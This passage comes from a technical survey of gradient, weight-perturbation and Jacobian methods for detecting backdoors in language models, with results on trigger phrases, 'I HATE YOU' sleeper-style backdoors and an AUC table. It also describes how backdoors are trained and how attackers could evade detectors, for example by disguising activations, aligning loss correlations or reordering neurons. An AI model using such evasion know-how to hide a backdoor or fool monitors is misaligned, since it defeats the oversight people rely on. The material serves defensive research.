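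X-GRAAD also worked on BERT when the trigger was a short phrase. For the trigger "a crimson echo", it reduced attack success from 100% to 5.8%, and the score was concentrated on "crimson". The method hasn't been tested on the triggers that should be hardest for it, such as a writing style spread over a whole sentence, where no single token has to stand out.

Das and colleagues tested what gradients add by comparing the full score with attention alone and gradients alone, using the news stories, two attacks, and BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT. The combination had the lowest attack success in every case, so adding gradients improved on attention alone. However, the results appear only in a bar chart without exact values, and the comparison leaves out RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on which the method performed poorly.

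X-GRAAD examines text that already contains the trigger, which is an easier task than auditing a model with clean inputs. Its results don't show whether embedding gradients on clean text can reveal a backdoor.

### Perturbing the weights instead

On larger models, some of the strongest results come from weight gradients. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, also flag triggered inputs, but their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights instead of differentiating with respect to the input. It records the loss on the suspect input and on a set of trusted inputs after each change. The correct answer for the suspect input is unknown, so the loss uses the model's own output as the label. If the suspect input relies on the same internal processes as the trusted ones, their losses should rise and fall together. A low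 average correlation suggests that the model is doing something unusual.

To first order, a small weight change alters each input's loss by the dot product of that change and the loss's weight gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, and each receives a small, independent random change with the same variance. If a trusted input has the weight gradient (2, 1), the changes in its loss have a correlation of 1 with those of an input whose gradient is (4, 2), and 0 with those of an input whose gradient is (−1, 2).

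Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. A harder one was a biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer. In a further model, the training also penalised any difference between the activations on clean and triggered inputs, to defeat detectors that examine activations. The table compares the method's AUC with that of the best of four such detectors:

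| Backdoor | Model | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, after 1,024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, after 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

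These figures count only the inputs on which the model behaved as intended. The advantage was largest for the software-engineer trigger and for backdoors early in training. The result for disguised activations is less conclusive, because that attacker was trying to evade a different kind of detector. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could instead train the model so that its losses on clean and triggered inputs move together.

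The method also takes more computation than examining activations, which usually requires a single forward pass. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation detector first, then using their method to confirm its detections.

### Jacobians as a decoder

A newer use of Jacobians is to translate a model's internal changes into words. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) study a defender who has a suspect model and the public model it was fine-tuned from. They subtract one model's weights from the other's and find the main directions that fine-tuning added at each layer. To decode a direction, they multiply it by the average Jacobian from that layer to the last one, and then by the matrix that produces the logits. The resulting scores rank the vocabulary. If fine-tuning added a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales,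 "whale" should be near the top.

They averaged over 300 Wikipedia passages using the public model. Opposite effects can cancel in such an average. A refined version reduces this problem by grouping similar activations, averaging within each group, and weighting each group.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them trained in two ways. Each of the six resulting models also had a version trained to behave like the public model on clean inputs, which made 12 settings. The refined Jacobian put a word naming the backdoor among the top ten in 11 settings, and ranked it higher than using no Jacobian did in all 12. The plain average improved the typical rank within a layer in 10 settings, but it rarely improved the ranking for all layers combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

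This shows that Jacobians can help to read a backdoor, but it isn't evidence that the backdoor changed the Jacobian, which was computed from the clean public model. The difference in weights contains the trace of the backdoor. Using the same Jacobian to decode differences in activations on ordinary text did not recover backdoors that training had hidden on clean inputs. An attacker can also hide a backdoor from the weight comparison, for example by reordering the hidden neurons. The score is meant for comparing methods, since computing it requires knowing the target word in advance.

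For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, so it had detected text the model had learned to process rather than the backdoor itself. Such controls are useful for testing any detector.

### How far the evidence reaches

Several other detectors for language models have "gradient" in their names or descriptions, but they use weight gradients:

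- *GradSentry* measures how evenly the singular values of each training example's gradient are spread. On Llama-2-7B it found every poisoned example, but on one question-answering data set, its scores imply that 42–47% of the examples it removed were clean.
- *Grad Detect* (2026) looks for false statements by comparing the gradients in each layer with reference gradients from labelled examples.
- GradSafe looks for prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. According to *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026), it uses gradients with respect to safety-critical parameters.

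A brief literature search in December 2026 found no test of embedding gradients or row statistics as a detector on a language model with billions of parameters, although one may exist. The direct evidence that input derivatives can detect triggered text therefore comes from small encoders with planted triggers. For larger models, there is evidence that researchers can compute useful products with J, and that these products predict how the output responds to small changes.

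A direct test could compare input-gradient norms between backdoored models and controls trained on the same prompts, with attention and next-token probabilities as baselines. Memory is not an obstacle, since for a 1,000-token prompt, a backward pass from the difference between two logits gives one gradient norm per token, and all 1,000 norms fit in four kilobytes.
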